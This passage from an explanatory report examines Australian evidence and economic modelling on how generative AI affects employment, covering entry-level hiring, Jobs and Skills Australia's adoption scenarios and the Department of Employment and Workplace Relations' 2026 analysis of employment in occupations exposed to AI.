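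Overseas figures in the technical notes may reflect the same problem. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, estimated that US demand for entry-level workers fell by about 35% between January 2023 and January 2025. But the job advertising site Indeed found that the entry-level share of US advertisements rose from 17% to 18% between 2022 and 2025. Both findings could be right if employers were advertising fewer jobs of every kind.

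The slight fall after 2022 is hard to interpret. It happened as generative AI spread, but it also came after an unusually strong labour market in which employers may have been more willing to hire beginners. The agency found no sign that the changes were linked to AI exposure. That counts against AI as the main cause, though it can't rule out a small effect.

The keywords are another weakness, because they match jobs that few people would call entry-level. The agency's definition includes experienced people who are starting a different career, and its results include executive posts open to people who have never been executives. The keyword "assistant" could also match an advertisement for an assistant director. If the data include many such advertisements, they could hide a fall in jobs for school leavers and graduates. The agency suggests separating people with no experience from career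 changers in future.

Online advertisements also don't cover all the jobs that young people do. Only 44% of businesses recruiting sales workers use recruitment websites and job boards, compared with 64% of those recruiting professionals. Sales assistant is the most common job for young Australians, so much of the hiring of young people probably doesn't appear in the data.

A narrower comparison can show changes that a national share does not. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Modestino and Cheng, 2026) compared US vacancies for junior and senior software developers before and after the release of ChatGPT, using data from Lightcast, which also supplied the Australian data. Junior vacancies fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones. This was a larger fall than in related technical occupations, and there was no such fall in mechanical engineering.

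Modestino and Cheng also found that experience requirements rose mainly because employers asked for more experience within the same job titles. A keyword search could miss this change if the advertisement still has "junior" in its title. Their results are not evidence that this happened in Australia, where the market for software developers may be different, but they show why a stable national average is weak evidence about any one occupation.

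There are signs of differences between Australian occupations too. The job site SEEK found that the early-career share of advertisements for human resources professionals fell by 0.7 percentage points in 2025, while AI was opening up opportunities for junior workers in some other white-collar fields, according to HRD's *Is AI reducing early-career roles in HR?*

Jobs and Skills Australia warns that effects may come later. Adoption was still early when it did the analysis, and pandemic disruption may have hidden a small effect. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later found that outcomes for young people had mostly held up by 2026. But Jobs and Skills Australia expects that AI could eventually reduce entry-level hiring for structured, routine work such as internal administration.

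According to the study, the remaining entry-level jobs will probably change too, with junior workers spending more time checking AI output and taking responsibility for it. That takes judgment, which many earlier workers developed by doing the routine tasks themselves.

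## When did the study expect jobs to change, and what has happened since?

Jobs and Skills Australia's modelling suggests the largest effects on employment may be a decade away, but this timing comes mostly from adoption dates the modellers chose. Up to February 2026 there was no sign of broad disruption, though employment had grown more slowly in the occupations most exposed to automation.

### Adoption and job losses in 2025

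AI adoption was early and uneven when the agency did its study. Business surveys from 2024 and early 2025 found that between 19% and 52% of Australian firms used AI. Most of these surveys covered AI of every kind, some had fewer than 200 respondents, and none had a sample designed to represent the whole economy. A much larger official survey in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, had found that 1% of firms used AI.

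Large firms and technology companies were ahead in adopting AI. Jobs and Skills Australia found that 57% of companies in the ASX 200, an index of large listed firms, mentioned AI investments in their 2024 annual reports. The software company ReadyTech brought generative AI into all its engineering teams within 12 months and reported that coding efficiency rose by more than 25%. Health, education and public administration moved more slowly because of tight budgets, regulation and the higher risks that mistakes carry.

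There was little sign of job losses. Among firms that reported group redundancies of 15 or more people in 2024, only 12 gave Gen AI or technological change as a reason, and many of those retrained some of the affected staff and moved them elsewhere in the company. The count is a rough guide to AI's effect because it misses firms that shrink by not replacing people who leave, and it may include job losses due to other technologies.

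Voice work was the clearest exception. One talent agency reported that narration work for content videos had fallen by around 80%, according to the Australian Association of Voice Actors, which has an interest in drawing attention to the losses. The figure covers only one agency and one kind of recording, but it shows how fast demand can fall when software can do nearly the whole job.

### How the economy-wide model works

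The agency worked with Victoria University on a computable general equilibrium model to explore what wider adoption might do. The model covers 124 industries and 97 occupation groups. It links industries, workers and households through prices and wages, so a change in one part of the economy affects the others.

The modellers first set up their model to reproduce the baseline, which was the agency's existing employment projections. They then used the exposure scores to estimate what share of each occupation's tasks firms could eventually automate or augment. Finally, they shifted tasks to AI between 2025 and 2050 along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

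Jobs and Skills Australia's technical notes give the equation behind this. Leaving out the terms that add tasks together, the amount of work done is:

Work done = (1 − φ − θ) × L + φ × (1 + λ) × L + θ × K

L is labour and K is the capital that replaces it. φ is the share of work that people do with AI, θ is the share that firms automate, and λ is the extra productivity of people working with AI.

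Suppose an office has 100 hours of work to do. It automates 13 of those hours, and AI makes staff 20% more productive on another 55. Those 55 hours now take about 46, so the office needs 78 hours of labour instead of 100. Automation accounts for 13 of the 22 hours saved and augmentation for the other nine.

In the model, all 22 hours become displaced labour. The displaced workers move to related occupations or industries, depending on their qualifications and what the new jobs pay, but moving takes time and wages adjust gradually. Meanwhile, higher productivity raises output and so increases the demand for labour, which eventually absorbs the displaced workers.

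### What the three scenarios showed

In the first scenario, automation and augmentation advance together and reach half of their potential use by 2033. In the second, the non-market sector, mainly health, education and public administration, takes 12 years to reach the halfway point, while other industries take eight. In the third, augmentation reaches half of its potential by 2030 and automation by 2035. In all three, automation and augmentation reach full potential by 2050.

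Employment grows in every scenario. It grows more slowly than in the baseline at first but faster later, and is above the baseline by 2050. The first scenario has the sharpest early slowdown and a strong rebound. Delaying the non-market sector's adoption of AI softens the slowdown but reduces the eventual gain. Jobs and Skills Australia concluded that the most significant effects might not appear for a decade.

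The agency considers the model more useful for comparing occupations than for predicting total employment. These are the groups with the largest losses and gains by 2050, relative to the baseline:

| Largest losses | Largest gains |
|---|---|
| General clerks | Cleaners and laundry workers |
| Receptionists | Midwifery and nursing professionals |
| Accounting clerks and bookkeepers | Business administration managers |
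| Sales, marketing and public relations professionals | Construction and mining labourers |
| Business and systems analysts, and programmers | Hospitality workers |

Because these losses are relative to the baseline, an occupation on the list may still grow. If it grew from 100,000 jobs to 120,000 in the scenario but to 130,000 in the baseline, the model would show a loss of 10,000. The list therefore doesn't show whether there will be fewer receptionists in 2050 than there are now.

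### How much of the timing was assumed?

The modellers expected the largest effects to be a decade away largely because of the adoption curves they used. An S-curve is steepest around its midpoint, and they put the midpoints between 2030 and 2037. Displacement is greatest when tasks are moving to AI fastest, so the largest disruption in the model had to come in the 2030s. If they had put the midpoint at 2028, it would have come sooner.

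The model also holds its exposure scores fixed until 2050. GPT-4 produced those scores, and AI has improved quickly since then, so firms may already be able to automate more than the model allows.

Other assumptions affect the size of the slowdown and the rebound. The modellers treated AI as free, although firms have to pay for software, data systems and training. The agency acknowledges that this exaggerates the productivity gains, which probably makes later employment growth look too strong. Only Australia adopts AI in the model, which leaves out competition from foreign firms that are also becoming more productive. The model adds no new tasks or occupations and keeps the workforce's mix of qualifications fixed. These two restrictions probably make the adjustment look harder than it would be.

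The treatment of augmentation is the hardest part of the model to defend, because the model calculates displaced labour from scores that were meant to exclude labour savings. This makes a real difference to the results, because in the third scenario augmentation causes the first slowdown, before most automation has happened. Some of the projected losses among programmers and marketing staff may have the same cause.

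The agency responds to such objections by saying that the scenarios are meant to "illustrate stylised relationships rather than forecast" employment. It says plainly that the adoption dates are assumptions and that saved time need not lead to job losses. That is a good defence of the modelling as an exercise. But the agency also concludes that Australia should have enough time to prepare, whatever the actual speed of the transition, and an illustration with assumed dates can't support that conclusion.

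### Where the 13% and 55% come from

According to the main report, the modellers assumed that Gen AI automates 13% of tasks on average and augments around 55%. They had to convert the exposure scores to get these figures, because the scores don't measure percentages of tasks.

The modellers fitted a Fréchet distribution to each occupation's scores to convert them into shares. This curve has a long tail, which allows for a few tasks that suit AI extremely well and many that suit it poorly. They then adjusted the results so that a task suited to both automation and augmentation wouldn't count twice. The shares are upper limits for a future in which firms use AI wherever it is more productive than a person.

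Lennox and Dixon (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Change in Australia*, used the same exposure scores with a different method and got different shares of automated and augmented tasks. In their model, firms pay for AI and choose the cheapest way to do each task, and AI automates 9.1% of tasks and augments 46.7%. Employment losses are again concentrated in lower-skilled white-collar work, with gains across blue-collar occupations. This gives some support to the earlier pattern, though both models depend on the same scores. The later model also holds total employment fixed and has no dates, so it can't be used to test whether the largest effects are a decade away.

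In their May working paper, Lennox and Dixon found that a curve with a fatter tail roughly doubles the GDP gain. They also found that the balance between automation and augmentation depends on how closely a task's suitability for one is correlated with its suitability for the other.

In March 2026 the Australian Government (2026) included the study's figures in its official response to a parliamentary inquiry into the digital transformation of workplaces. It listed generative AI's potential to augment around 55% of tasks and automate 13% among the study's key findings. "Potential" is a fair word because the figures are upper limits, but the response doesn't mention that they are assumptions in an economic model. A reader would probably take them for measurements of Australian work.

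The same government response also said that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations would compare employment trends in occupations with different levels of exposure. This use suits the study better because it needs only a rough ranking of occupations, and no prediction of how quickly firms will adopt AI.

### What had happened to jobs by February 2026

The department (DEWR) published *AI and employment in Australia* on 8 July 2026. The paper used quarterly Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) figures on employment by occupation from February 2015 to February 2026, and split the period at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

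The labour market as a whole looked healthy. Unemployment was 4.2% in February 2026, lower than at any point in the decade before the pandemic. The department also measured the share of workers who would have to change occupations for one quarter's mix of jobs to match the previous quarter's. That share had fallen from 5.9% to 5.5% since November 2022, whereas widespread disruption should raise it.

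The hiring rate was weaker, with 4.2% of workers having started with their employer in the previous three months, compared with an average of 5.1% before the pandemic. The department had explanations for this other than AI, including higher interest rates and fewer people moving between jobs.

The differences between occupations were more suggestive of an effect. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to automation had grown by 5.6% since November 2022, compared with 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. The whole gap opened after the start of 2024, and by February 2026 slightly fewer people worked in the most exposed occupations than two years earlier.

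Unemployment has changed in a similar way. In November 2022, the unemployment rate was 1.2 percentage points lower among people whose last job was in one of the most exposed occupations than among people from the least exposed. Three years later the gap was 0.2 points, but it had already been shrinking before ChatGPT was released.

#### Did AI cause the slower growth?

Clerical work was declining long before generative AI, so slow growth in exposed occupations is weak evidence of AI's effect on its own. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations therefore used a statistical model to test whether the relationship between exposure and employment growth had changed after November 2022. It estimated that employment in an occupation with an exposure score one standard deviation above average was about 2% lower in February 2026 than it would have been under the earlier trend.

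To test the result, the department repeated the analysis 1,000 times on different random selections of occupations. The estimate was negative in just over 95% of the repetitions, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual occupations. The effect was stronger when the department allowed firms a year to respond to ChatGPT.

Other checks were less favourable. The result depended on the choice of exposure measure, and it was no longer statistically significant when the department left the pandemic out of the earlier period. There was no relationship under a different standard statistical method. When the department used job advertisements instead of employment, the estimate turned positive but was not statistically significant.

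Even a result that passed every check wouldn't show that AI caused it. The department had no data on which firms had adopted AI. Migration, the recovery from the pandemic or a shift in demand could have affected exposed occupations differently from others at around the same time. The least exposed fifth includes aged and disabled carers, for example, so strong growth in care work would widen the gap between the two groups even if AI had no effect.

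The department calls its results suggestive rather than definitive, which seems right. Employment minister Amanda Rishworth said in a Department of Employment and Workplace Relations media release that AI was "not currently causing upheaval in the labour market". The evidence supports that statement, but it doesn't rule out a small effect on exposed occupations.

The results also don't show when the largest effects will come. A small shortfall in early 2026 is consistent with either a slow transition that peaks in the 2030s or a faster one that has just begun. The department's quarterly estimates vary a lot, but they are more clearly negative in recent quarters than just after ChatGPT's release.

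### Clerks, programmers and graduates

Employment has risen in some of the occupations with the highest automation scores and fallen in others. By February 2026 there were more human resource clerks and slightly more telemarketers than in November 2022. The numbers of keyboard operators and filing clerks had barely changed, while call centre employment had fallen. Unemployment rates for clerical and administrative workers and for professionals had both risen back to their pre-pandemic levels.

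The economy-wide model puts programmers in one of the five occupation groups that lose most by 2050. Yet the number of software and applications programmers rose by 25% after November 2022, to 199,000. This doesn't refute the model, which compares employment with a baseline and projects the largest effects later, but it is a reason not to treat the list of losing occupations as a guide to the next few years.

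According to the workplace news site People Matters, the software company Atlassian has cut around 1,600 jobs and WiseTech Global, another software company, around 2,000. Both employ people overseas, so some of those jobs may have been outside Australia, and a firm that cuts staff while investing in AI hasn't necessarily replaced them with it. In the same article, a Deloitte partner said that AI wasn't causing widespread redundancies but was beginning to influence hiring.

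If employers are hiring less because of AI, young graduates should be among the first affected. Most of the figures up to February 2026 are reassuring. Graduates aged 20 to 24 had an unemployment rate of 5.4%, lower than at any time in the five years before the pandemic. The share working in occupations that usually need a degree rose from 51.1% in November 2022 to 52.2% three years later.

There are also some warning signs. Young graduates still have a lower unemployment rate than people of the same age without a degree, but the gap has narrowed. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations also cites a 2026 working paper by Gross, based on linked government records, which found some signs of lower hiring rates for younger workers in exposed occupations. Across all ages, Gross found that hiring and earnings were no worse in exposed occupations than in others. Youth unemployment rose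 in March and April 2026, after the period the department studied.

AI adoption has continued to spread. The Australian Government said in March 2026 that more than a third of small and medium-sized businesses had adopted AI. That figure doesn't measure how much work they use it for, and a business that occasionally drafts emails with a chatbot may have no reason to change its staffing.

Researchers at National Australia Bank (NAB) have reached much the same view of employment as the department. Their *Australian economy getting real about AI* reports slower growth in more exposed occupations since late 2022, and notes that this is difficult to attribute solely to AI.

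The evidence from job advertisements is contradictory. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) reports that in 2025 Australian advertisements grew faster than in any other year since 2012, at every level of exposure to AI. The department, using the government's Internet Vacancy Index, found that by February 2026 advertisements had fallen by at least 37% from their November 2022 level, at every level of exposure. PwC used data from Lightcast, and differences in which advertisements the two sources collect may explain part of the conflict. Until someone resolves it, advertisements are a poor basis for judging how AI has affected hiring.

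February 2026 was also the last month for which the ABS published employment under the old classification of occupations. It planned to resume publishing in late 2026 under the new one, so the department will have to convert its data before it can tell whether the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations is still growing.
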